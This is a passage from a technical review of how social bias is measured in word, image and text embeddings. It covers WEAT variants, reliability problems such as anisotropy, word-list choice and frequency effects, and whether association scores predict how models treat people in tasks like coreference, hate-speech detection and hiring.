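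Eight of the 15 tests matched documented human biases, including some on race and gender. The other seven came from IATs with only a few pictures, so they may have lacked statistical power. Steed and Caliskan note that a positive result applies strictly to the pictures in the test. It extends to "women" or "careers" only if the pictures represent those categories well, and pictures show much besides the category. If the career pictures happened to show men in suits, for example, the test would partly compare men with men. These tests also require choosing a layer, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that the right one depends on the model and how it was trained.

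CLIP models place pictures and texts in the same space, which allows a cross-modal test. With the formulas unchanged, the targets can be two sets of faces and the attributes two sets of words, so abstract attributes such as "pleasant" don't need pictures. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, with standardized photographs of people who had stated their own race. White faces were more strongly associated with in-group words than other faces were, with effect sizes above 0.4 in the comparison with Asian faces. Another study, summarized in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), found that CLIP models dissociate human characteristics such as emotion from pictures of objectified women. Maps of the models' attention showed it moving from the face to the chest.

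Even standardized photographs of two groups can differ in expression or age. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) dealt with this by using synthetic faces in which one attribute changes at a time. More smiling made CLIP's social judgements more positive, so photographs in which one group smiles more would give a misleading score. The formulas also work for embeddings of other media, including speech (where the test is called SpEAT) and video.

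### Beyond a single score for two groups

WEAT's d measures the gap between two groups' associations, but not how positive or negative each group's association is. Suppose two musical instruments have associations with pleasantness of 0.12 and 0.08, and two weapons have −0.08 and −0.12. The gap between the averages is 0.20, and d is about 1.70. Adding 0.15 to all four values leaves the gap, the standard deviation and d unchanged, but both groups are now closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, the instruments more so. When the groups are people, the same d could therefore reflect hostility towards one group or only a weaker liking for it.

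*ML-EAT* (2024) addresses this by reporting results at three levels. The top level is the usual effect size, d. The middle level is a separate effect size for each target group, which shows whether that group is more associated with A or B. The bottom level is the association of each group with each attribute. Each of the two groups can be more associated with A, with B or with neither, which makes nine possible patterns. In GloVe, the test on young and old people's names (d = 1.21) and the test on instruments and weapons (d = 1.53) both have large effect sizes but different patterns.

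The lower levels can also show that a measurement is fragile. *ML-EAT* found cosines of around 0.99 in GPT-2, a symptom of anisotropy, so effects that look large come from tiny differences between cosines. In a cross-modal test of CLIP, changing the text prompt reversed the sign of the comparison between White and Black faces.

WEAT is also limited to comparing two groups with two attributes, so comparing Asian, Black and White people takes three separate tests. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, proposed SD-WEAT, a version that doesn't need the attribute words sorted into two groups. It puts all the attribute words in one pool, draws four at random, splits these into two pairs and calculates d. It repeats this 100 times and uses the standard deviation of the 100 values as the bias score. The average wouldn't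 work as a score because each draw is as likely to favour one side as the other, so the values cancel out.

If the targets differ in how they relate to the pooled words, d should vary widely between draws. But d also varies for arbitrary words, so Gray and colleagues compare the score with a control built from random vocabulary. Across the ten original tests in GloVe, SD-WEAT scores correlated with ordinary effect sizes at 0.786. Terms for several racial groups could go into one pool, but they left that to future studies. The score is always positive, so finding which group the bias is against would require examining the individual draws.

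### Other languages

Some of the words in the test lists are difficult to carry over into other languages. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, machine-translated the lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish, and asked native speakers to correct them. They translated "friend" into German as both "Freund" and "Freundin", because using only the masculine form would have created a gender bias in the test. They dropped the tests on race and age because most of the American names were missing from the other languages' vocabularies.

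The results, from embeddings trained on Wikipedia, vary widely. The association of science with men had an effect size of 1.30 in English, 1.16 in Spanish and 0.05 in German. Lauscher and Glavaš take the low German scores as a sign that German texts are less biased. The Turkish scores are a reason for caution about such conclusions, because they were 1.72 for science and −0.88 for mathematics, even though both tests concern the same stereotype. Effect sizes on the careers test varied much less, from 1.59 to 1.87 across all seven languages, but that test used the same English first names in each.

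Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, extended the tests to 24 languages. An English word may need a phrase in Vietnamese or Thai, or have several good translations, so the two target sets can differ in size. The researchers therefore changed the test statistic to compare averages instead of sums. Native speakers also added words, such as "anemone" in Greek and "rose hip" in Danish, to the flower set. For India, the researchers added tests on caste and religion, which people there can often infer from a surname.

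These corrections changed the findings. In Korean, human translations gave larger effects than Google Translate in all six tests. But in German, the machine translations showed a significant gender bias that disappeared when the researchers used human translations with all the gendered forms and local words. A larger effect is not necessarily more accurate, but a test whose results depend on the translator cannot be used to rank languages by bias.

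The choice of vectors is as unsettled in other languages as in English. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten ways of extracting them and favoured those in which the distances between pairs of words in a set varied most, because they expected these to respond more to changes in the word lists. BERT's start marker, which SEAT relies on, did badly by this criterion. For their main analysis they averaged over all layers and word pieces. With these averaged vectors, Chinese and Japanese showed consistently positive bias, but the results were mixed or negative with vectors that ignore context.

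### Text-embedding models

Developers now sell or give away models that only turn text into vectors, mostly for search. These models are easy to test because researchers can use the vectors directly, whereas for closed chat models they have had to use prompts instead. Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo tested five such embedding models from 2023 and 2024 in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, using the 100,000 most frequent words in GloVe's vocabulary. They gave each word a WEFAT score, with word lists for two groups as the attributes. The table shows how many words were associated with each group. "Strongly" means an effect size of at least 0.8.

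| Model | Closer to female than male words | Strongly female / strongly male | Closer to White than Black words | Closer to White than Asian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 63% | 20,174 / 6,629 | 81% | 51% |
| BGE-M3 (open) | 54% | 15,825 / 8,998 | 96% | 52% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 33% | 8,604 / 23,695 | 85% | 49% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 29% | 9,275 / 34,546 | 82% | 32% |
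| Microsoft E5-large-v2 (open) | 14% | 2,895 / 26,358 | 91% | 75% |

(For BGE-M3, the paper's chart has 54% of the words leaning male, which contradicts its own table of counts.)

The results for gender differ between models, but in all of them at least four words in five are closer to the White list than to the Black list. The lists may explain much of this racial result. ChatGPT generated them, and they consist mostly of nationalities, such as "American", "British" and "French" for White people and "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Nigerian" for Black people. Ordinary English words are probably closer to "American" than to "Congolese" because "American" occurs in many more kinds of text. WEAT would cancel out this general tendency by comparing two sets of targets, but a test that uses one target word at a time cannot.

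The same problem affects the results for particular fields. Chuthamsatid and colleagues selected 622 words associated with large technology companies and found that most of them leaned male in three of the five models. In Google's model, 81% of these words leaned male, but so did 71% of the whole vocabulary. In Microsoft's, the figures were 90% and 86%. OpenAI's model associated 69% of the technology words with women, close to its 63% for all words. Most of the apparent bias about technology therefore came from each model's general lean. Topics were more consistent across the models. Frequent words with a clear female lean often concerned healthcare, beauty or fashion, and those with a clear male lean often concerned sports, business or technology.

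## How reliable is an association score?

A reliable score stays much the same when a researcher changes something that should not matter, such as swapping one sensible word list for another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as an indicator that associations known from people also occur in text. Researchers later began using it to predict how biased an embedding space is. This requires a more reliable test, because a test that can detect an association may still not show accurately which of two models has more of it.

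### Separation is not size

The effect size, d, measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are. In the worked example with "engineer", "programmer", "nurse" and "librarian", the associations were 0.30, 0.20, −0.10 and 0.00. If we divide all four by 100, the gap between the two averages shrinks from 0.30 to 0.003. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so d stays at 1.64 and the p-value at 1/6.

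A model with a larger gap can even have a smaller d. Suppose one model gives the first two words associations of 0.50 and 0.10, and the other two −0.10 and −0.50. A second model gives 0.02 to each of the first two and −0.02 to each of the others. The gap is 15 times as large in the first model (0.60 against 0.04), but d is 1.44 there and 1.73 in the second, because the second model gives the words within each set identical associations. In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) found something similar in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Stereotypically male and female jobs separated clearly in a short list of job titles and less well in a longer one, but d was higher for the longer list.

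An effect size of zero does not guarantee neutrality either. If "engineer" and "programmer" have associations of 0.30 and 0.10, and "nurse" and "librarian" have the same two values, all four words lean male but d is 0. If all four have exactly the same value, d is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. *The SAME score* gives the example of "secretary" and "engineer", which could both be closer to "he" than to "she" by the same amount without affecting WEAT.

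Schröder and colleagues propose two requirements for a bias score. It should be zero only if every word in the test is equally close to both groups, and its highest and lowest possible values should not depend on the attribute words. WEAT's d meets only the second requirement, since its limits are always −2 and 2. The association of a single word meets only the first. It equals

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, a − b) × ‖a − b‖

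where a and b are the averages of the two sets of attribute vectors after scaling each vector to length 1. The largest possible association is therefore ‖a − b‖, which varies from model to model. For 25 pairs of gender words, Schröder and colleagues report values from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet. The XLNet figure cannot come from this formula, because two averages of unit vectors can never be more than 2 apart. They probably left the vectors at their original lengths, so the table is weak evidence of how much the limits of cosine scores differ.

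Researchers can easily remedy this by publishing each group's average association and its spread next to d, much as *ML-EAT* does. Schröder and colleagues advise using WEAT, always with its p-value, to confirm that a bias exists but not to measure its size.

### The choice of words

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that changing the attribute words can easily reverse the result of a small test. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The order of "dog" and "cat" also reversed when "manly" and "womanly" replaced "masculine" and "feminine". In the test with "manly" and "womanly", the two associations differed by only 0.001, but d was 2, because d is always 2 or −2 when each target set has a single word.

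Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant, with p-values of 0. But with one word per set, there are only two ways to split the words, so a p-value that counts ties cannot fall below 0.5. The example proves that a researcher can choose the direction of a one-word test. Doing the same with 25 words per set would take more effort, but the method doesn't prevent it.

Even researchers who aren't trying to steer the result have to choose a word list. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, suggest treating any list as a sample from all the lists one could defend. They repeatedly resampled the words, recalculated DirectBias (the average absolute cosine with a gender direction) and looked at the spread of scores. An embedding trained on Reddit's politics forum scored higher than one trained on its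 picture forum, but the difference was well within the spread (p > 0.5). The programming forum's score was higher still, and that difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The same study found that DirectBias falls as the number of dimensions rises, even with the same training text. This is mostly because cosines tend to be closer to zero in higher dimensions. Two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.11 in 50 dimensions and 0.05 in 300, so an embedding can appear less biased just because it has more dimensions. Changing the number of dimensions often affected the score more than changing the text did, and it reversed which of the Twitter and Wikipedia embeddings scored higher. The ranking of occupations from most male to most female was fairly stable from 128 dimensions upwards, so rankings of words within one embedding are more reliable than comparisons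 of scores between embeddings.

The gender direction can depend on one or two word pairs. Schröder and colleagues computed a direction in BERT from each of 25 pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and found that the directions hardly correlated. The principal component meant to summarize them mostly reflected two unusual pairs, and it represented the other 23 better when those two were removed. Anyone who combines word pairs into one direction can first check whether the pairs' individual directions agree and whether a few pairs dominate.

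### Word frequency and RIPA

Word frequency can create an association that isn't in the text. In GloVe and word2vec, the dot product of two word vectors approximately reflects how strongly the words co-occur. A neutral word, which co-occurs equally with two attribute words, should therefore have the same dot product with both. But cosine similarity also divides by the vectors' lengths, which depend on how common the words are, so the neutral word's similarity to the two attribute words can differ.

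In an invented example, a neutral target word has a vector of length 3 and a dot product of 6 with each of two attribute words. If the attribute vectors have lengths of 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.50 and 0.40, so the target has an association of 0.10 only because of frequency. A second neutral word, also of length 3 but with dot products of 3, has cosines of 0.25 and 0.20 and an association of 0.05, so comparing the two targets still leaves an error of 0.05.

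The proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues assumes that the embedding reproduces the co-occurrence data perfectly, which no real embedding does. They also note that common gender words come in pairs of similar frequency, such as "boy" and "girl", so the effect of unequal frequencies often goes unnoticed. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are not paired in this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but the argument about frequency does not fully support this, because unequal frequencies can create an apparent bias where none exists and could equally hide a real one.

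Their alternative is the relational inner product association (RIPA):

β(w) = w · b

For gender, b is the same kind of direction that DirectBias uses, scaled to length 1. Unlike DirectBias, RIPA keeps the sign and does not divide by the length of w. If a single pair (x, y) defines the direction and the embedding reproduces its data perfectly, RIPA in word2vec is proportional to

log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

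which compares how often w occurs near x with how often it occurs near y. A researcher can calculate this ratio from the training text and see whether the embedding has exaggerated it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in Wikipedia text with those in word2vec vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding, so training had not increased it. For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The score for "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values indicate a female association. Their explanation is that words can have similar vectors because they share many contexts, even if they seldom occur together.

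RIPA also has limits. It has no significance test, because one cannot tell from the vectors alone how many co-occurrences lie behind an association. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that RIPA needs paired group words and that it emphasizes single words, although some stereotypes matter only in aggregate. Because it needs pairs, RIPA cannot simply replace WEAT's race tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that the choice of pair has little effect, since "king" and "queen" should give nearly the same direction as "man" and "woman". This is true only if the directions are roughly parallel, which they were not in BERT.

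### Short lists and false confidence

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to the averaging inside WEAT. The test treats each target word's average association as a single data point, which discards the variation among the cosines being averaged. If single cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08 and each attribute set has eight words, the average of eight cosines minus the average of another eight has a standard deviation of only 0.04. Averaging therefore makes a gap of 0.04 look twice as large, because it equals one standard deviation of the averaged scores but only half a standard deviation of the original cosines.

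To illustrate the danger, they simulated tests with 16 target words and no bias, drawing every cosine from the same normal distribution. One test had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value, although a plot of the cosines showed two heavily overlapping groups. The 95% confidence interval for the groups' difference in closeness to the first attribute set ran from 0.005 to 0.061, and the interval for the second set included zero.

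Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report that about 38% of their bias-free simulations gave an effect of 1.27 or more in either direction. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because with 16 independent words, chance alone should produce an effect that large only about 1% of the time. The permutation test therefore raises false alarms less often than they suggest. Their point about size still holds, because d can be large even when the difference in cosines is too small to notice on a plot.

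They fit a hierarchical Bayesian model to the individual cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) instead of using WEAT. For each group word, such as "muslim" or "priest", the model estimates four average distances: to stereotypes about its own group, to stereotypes about other groups, to ordinary descriptions of people, and to neutral words. It also estimates overall averages and pulls the estimates for individual words towards them, which makes the results more stable when there are few data. The model gives a range of plausible values for each average instead of a single score.

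Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to lists on religion, gender and race in three embeddings. The ranges were wide, the differences between the four kinds of attribute were mostly small, and individual words behaved very differently. The attributes closest to "muslim" were mostly stereotypes about Muslims. But stereotypes about other religions were also closer to "muslim" than the neutral words were, so part of the closeness was unrelated to the specific stereotype. For "priest", the closest attributes were ordinary descriptions of people. They conclude that the short lists in common use usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

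A wide range means that a religion test with 15 group words and 11 attributes can't establish whether bias is present or absent. The model also has no term for individual attribute words, so an unusual word could still affect many of the distances at once. Longer word lists and control words would help, and any researcher can add control words to an ordinary WEAT.

### Anisotropy and whitening

Anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions, affects the cosines themselves. In the two-dimensional example with "nurse" (4, 3), "woman" (3, 4) and "man" (1, 0), the two cosines with "nurse" differed by 0.16. If we give all three words a third coordinate of 20, the cosines become 0.998 and 0.979, and the difference shrinks to 0.02. The differences between the word vectors are unchanged, but the vectors now share a large component that doesn't distinguish the words.

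In real models, crowding can change d because it shrinks some differences more than others. Shrinking them all equally would leave d unchanged, since d does not depend on scale. A few directions in which the vectors vary widely dominate the cosines and mask differences in the other directions. Depending on where the test words lie, this can inflate, hide or reverse an association.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this with whitening, a transformation that makes the vectors vary equally in all directions. They first collect up to 100,000 reference vectors from the model, using Wikipedia text for most of the models, and calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together. They then transform each vector x in the test:

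z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ), with Σ^(−1/2) = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

Subtracting μ removes the component that all words share. The columns of U are the main directions of variation, and Λ holds the variance along each. Multiplying by Λ^(−1/2) divides the component along each direction by its standard deviation, so it shrinks a direction with variance 100 by a factor of 10 and stretches one with variance 0.01 by the same factor. This transformation, called ZCA whitening, moves the vectors less on average than any other that equalizes the variance. The same WEAT formulas are then applied to the new vectors.

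Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Two of the models are versions of SimCSE, made by further training BERT and RoBERTa to tell sentences apart. In the table, "word similarity" is the rank correlation between a model's cosine similarities for pairs of words and people's ratings of how related the words are. The last two columns show the number of tests that were significant at the 0.05 level.

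| Model | Mean cosine of random vectors, before → after | Word similarity, before → after | Tests that lost significance | Tests that gained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 → 0.013 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 3 | 0 |
| GloVe | 0.192 → 0.040 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 1 | 0 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 → 0.001 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 1 | 3 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 → 0.001 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 → 0.002 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 3 | 2 |
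| RoBERTa | 0.954 → 0.001 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 → 0.001 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 2 | 3 |

After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost significance, 10 gained it, and 48 stayed as they were. Some of these changes were small moves across the significance threshold, while other results shifted by more than 0.5 in d without crossing it. Counting those shifts too, whitening changed 29 of the 70 results.

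GPT-2 shows the problem most clearly. Its vectors had a mean cosine of 0.997, so almost all of them pointed the same way. Whitening changed its score for instruments and weapons from −0.87 to +1.05, and its score for flowers and insects from 0.25 to 1.13. Taken at face value, the −0.87 was a strong association between weapons and pleasantness, and it counted as "not significant" only because WEAT is one-sided. Guo and Caliskan had found similarly odd results in GPT-2. The whitened scores suggest that the model had learned the ordinary associations but that the geometry of its vectors hid them.

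Eight of the 12 losses were in race tests, and Ono and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. BERT's three race effects fell from 0.55, 1.19 and 1.18 to −0.30, 0.31 and 0.41, and none of the new values was significant. The eight losses are not independent, since two of the three race tests use the same names. Those two tests should differ in their attribute words, but their effect sizes are identical to two decimal places in both GloVe and word2vec, so the researchers may have run one test twice on those embeddings. In the RoBERTa version of SimCSE, whitening strengthened all three racial associations instead of weakening them.

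The whitening formula almost guarantees a lower mean cosine, so the fall is not evidence that the new scores are right. The word-similarity ratings are better evidence, and they support whitening for the most crowded models. Results on them barely changed for the SimCSE models, and on a separate benchmark of sentence similarity, scores fell significantly for word2vec, BERT and both SimCSE models. In the RoBERTa version of SimCSE, whitening also reduced the instruments-and-weapons effect from 1.47 to 0.15. If the return of that association in GPT-2 is evidence for whitening, this reduction is evidence against it. Whitening stretches the directions with little variance, which may amplify noise as well as meaning.

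Ono and colleagues did not test how much the results depend on the reference text or on a small constant they add to the variances for stability. Their models date from 2013 to 2021 and are tiny by current standards, so it is unknown how often such changes occur in today's embedding models. They recommend checking a model's anisotropy before running an association test, and publishing whitened scores alongside the original ones. Even with perfect geometry, cosine would fairly measure only association inside the model, not how the model treats people.

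### What a two-pole race axis hides

Many studies measure racial associations with an axis between two groups, usually the average vector of one set of names minus the average of another. They project other words onto this axis and treat a score of zero as neutral. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions that assumption. If white people are the unmarked norm in a body of text, ordinary vocabulary will lie closer to their names, and the middle of the axis will not be neutral.

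The study built axes from African and European names in three embeddings and projected 180 everyday words onto them. In an embedding of Wikipedia and news text, at least 99% of these words fell on the European side for every set of names. In embeddings of Google News and South African news, the words also leaned European on average, but much less. Word frequency explained less than 17% of the variation in the words' positions. But with rarer neutral words, the lean in Google News moved modestly towards the African side for most sets of names.

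The axis also depended more on similarity to one group's names than to the other's. It mainly reflected similarity to the African names in Google News and to the European names in South African news. In 87% of the comparisons, the dominant group was the one whose similarities to the neutral words varied more. This is largely expected because a difference between two quantities mostly follows the one that varies more, but it means that using equal numbers of names from each group does not ensure a balanced axis.

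The lean may reflect "whiteness as the norm". A simpler explanation is that English text mentions people with European names more often and in more everyday settings, although *Whose Centre Holds?* would count such repetition as one way a norm arises. The choice of neutral words is also questionable, because the five people who rated them for racial associations hardly agreed with one another.

The criticism applies most directly to projections of single words. If European names are generally close to all ordinary words, that closeness should largely cancel out in WEAT's race tests. Researchers who use an axis can project neutral words onto it first and report the similarity to each group separately.

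Some earlier work made the reference group explicit. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (2020) assigned White as the default race, following psychological research on how people perceive racial categories, and compared the other groups with it. The choice of names also matters. *Anchoring race* found that sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable axes than other categories did, and that American names, which WEAT uses, generalized less well.

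### Careful statistics in a hiring audit

Companies that match applicants with jobs often turn résumés and job advertisements into vectors and rank them by similarity. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026), who works at the staffing company Randstad, audited six public or custom-trained models that produce such vectors. Yadav mainly used 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions, each labelled as a man's or a woman's. For each profession, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between the men's and women's biographies and took a higher average to mean less bias.

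The first significance test was flawed because it treated every pairing of a man's and a woman's biography as a separate observation. Each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. Counting them separately gave up to 290 million observations in one profession, and a difference of 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero as a result.

Yadav compared the models profession by profession, which gives 28 paired differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks these differences by size and checks whether they mostly go in one direction. To estimate the uncertainty within each profession, Yadav resampled the biographies. This is quick because, for vectors of length 1, the average pairwise cosine between two groups equals the dot product of their average vectors.

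The audit compared two ways of adapting the model E5-Base. Training it to separate relevant from irrelevant texts lowered the similarity score by 0.012, which was not significant (p = 0.22). Knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, lowered the score from 0.776 to 0.599. The score fell for all 28 professions, which gives the smallest p-value the test allows, about 0.000000007.

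When Yadav centred the vectors or removed their main directions of variation, this large and highly significant difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. The measure is prone to this problem because it has no baseline, since it doesn't compare men's biographies with other men's. A model that spreads all biographies further apart therefore looks more biased, and one that crowds them together, as GPT-2 does, would look almost perfectly fair.

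Yadav accepts that the biographies alone are not conclusive and relies on agreement with StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones. On StereoSet, the distilled E5-Base favoured stereotypes about professions by 0.013 (p = 0.0004), compared with 0.002 for the original model. But on race, the original model significantly favoured stereotypes and the distilled one did not. The model trained on relevance scored slightly higher than the distilled one on both race and gender, though neither score was significant. With 24 tests and no correction for their number, one or two significant results would be likely by chance.

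The evidence therefore suggests that distillation increases stereotyping about professions, but the evidence is weak for other kinds of bias. Yadav did not test whether any of the models ranked equally qualified women and men differently.

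## Do association scores predict how a model treats people?

An association test might show that a model links nursing with women. That link would cause a hospital's shortlisting program built on the model to turn away qualified men only if the program uses the part of the vector that carries the link, the link counts against men in the program's decisions, and the applicants' qualifications don't outweigh it. Researchers usually test these conditions together by measuring both association and treatment in many models, then checking whether models with stronger associations also treat groups more unequally.

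### Embeddings made more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, but knew of no research confirming that less bias in embeddings means less bias in applications. To test this, they trained word2vec and fastText embeddings on English and Spanish text and varied how biased the embeddings were. One method edits the training text. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and deleting some like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. The other edits the finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. After each change, the researchers recalculated WEAT's effect size and trained a new system on the altered embedding.

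One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the benchmark WinoBias, one sentence reads "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and its counterpart has "she" instead of "he". The pronoun refers to the physician in both, so a system that does better with "he" is relying on a stereotype. The other task was detecting hate speech in tweets. In English, the researchers compared precision and recall for tweets aimed at men and at women. In Spanish, they looked at hostility to women and to migrants.

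No correlation held across all the conditions. The clearest was a moderate one in coreference with word2vec, where higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps. Coreference with fastText showed none. (FastText builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, so changing one word's associations also affects words with similar spellings.) English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship, but the gap in recall had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT scores among embeddings with edited vectors and a moderate negative one among those with edited training text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition.

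Even unaltered, fastText and word2vec embeddings gave opposite results. The English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

### Do both measures concern the same bias?

A weak correlation may only mean that the two measures concern different biases. For example, an association test on mathematics and the arts might not predict how a system handles physicians and secretaries. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues examined this explanation with 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022). For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, such as Asian, Black and white people. They then checked whether models with large variation on one measure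 also had large variation on another.

With the original word lists, few of the correlations were significantly positive. CEAT, for example, uses pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the output measures concerned toxicity, so Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones. CEAT's correlation with the toxicity of generated text then rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender and from 0.19 to 0.56 for religion, but stayed at 0.41 for race. Many of the new correlations were still not significant, and the 0.91 comes from only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text.

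Other kinds of matching helped less. Restricting two measures of racial stereotypes to the same four groups raised their correlation only from −0.18 to 0.08 (p = 0.80). The output measures were also too sensitive to a model's settings for any association score to correlate well with them. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its word choices more random, the share of sentences that a classifier marked as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

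Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, revisited the original experiment and took WEAT's word lists from the task data. For WinoBias, the target words were the dataset's stereotypically male and female jobs, and the attribute words were "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets, of harmless tweets and of each group. They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and calculated the rank correlation between WEAT scores and the gaps in performance. The ranges below cover both kinds of embedding and several measures of performance.

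| Word lists | Gender gap in coreference | Gender gap in hate speech | Racial gap in hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |
| Lists from the task data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the lists produced a strong correlation for coreference, where there had been none, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hateful, so the detector's errors depend on more than the closeness of a few words. With the original lists, they did not reproduce even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec.

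The strong result needs some qualification. Katô and Miyao used the new lists to alter the embeddings as well as to measure them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better measurement. WinoBias is also very similar to an association test, since it tests which of two jobs a system matches to a pronoun. The correlation shows that moving "physician" closer to "he" in the embeddings changes how a system resolves "he", but not that it changes whom an employer interviews. Even when the WEAT score was 0, a gap of about 0.1 remained in F1, which combines precision and recall.

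*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a 2021 survey, found that intrinsic measures of bias in five BERT-type models often disagreed with one another when the templates or the choice of vectors changed, and that they did not correlate with unfair allocation in later tasks. It recommends combining several intrinsic measures with tests on the task itself.

### Strong associations and unchanged decisions

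Researchers elicit associations from closed chat models through prompts. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, call this an output-level approach and treat the model's answers as a proxy for its internal associations. They point out that the studies casting doubt on intrinsic measures tested only measures that require access to the model.

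*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames to test whether elicited associations predict decisions. In Santiago, some surnames are concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods and suggest high status. The study gave eight current models 1,032 prompts each. To measure association, it asked each model to divide 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. The score was the number of points given to high-status options. The study compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones, and with ten rare ones to check whether the models were reacting only to unusual names.

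Abdullah X measured treatment by having the models score invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, with everything else unchanged. A non-significant difference may only mean that a test is imprecise, so Abdullah X decided in advance to count effects smaller than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction as practically zero.

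| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions (standard deviations) | Shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
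| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

All of the eight models except GPT-5.4 Nano gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. In five models, the effect on decisions was demonstrably within the margin. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell whether theirs was too, and Llama 4 Maverick slightly favoured elite surnames (p = 0.04).

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations can matter. If scores are normally distributed and the top 10% of applicants are accepted, an advantage of that size raises a group's acceptance rate from 10% to about 12%. But the largest estimate among the five models was 0.031, which would raise the rate only to about 10.5%.

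Across the eight models, the correlation between association and the effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with a strong link. This correlation uses raw score points, although some models scored the same profiles on very different scales. With the standardized effects in the table, the correlation is about −0.19. Neither correlation is very informative, because nearly all the effects are close to zero and there is little to predict. The results for individual models are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but showed no measurable preference in its decisions.

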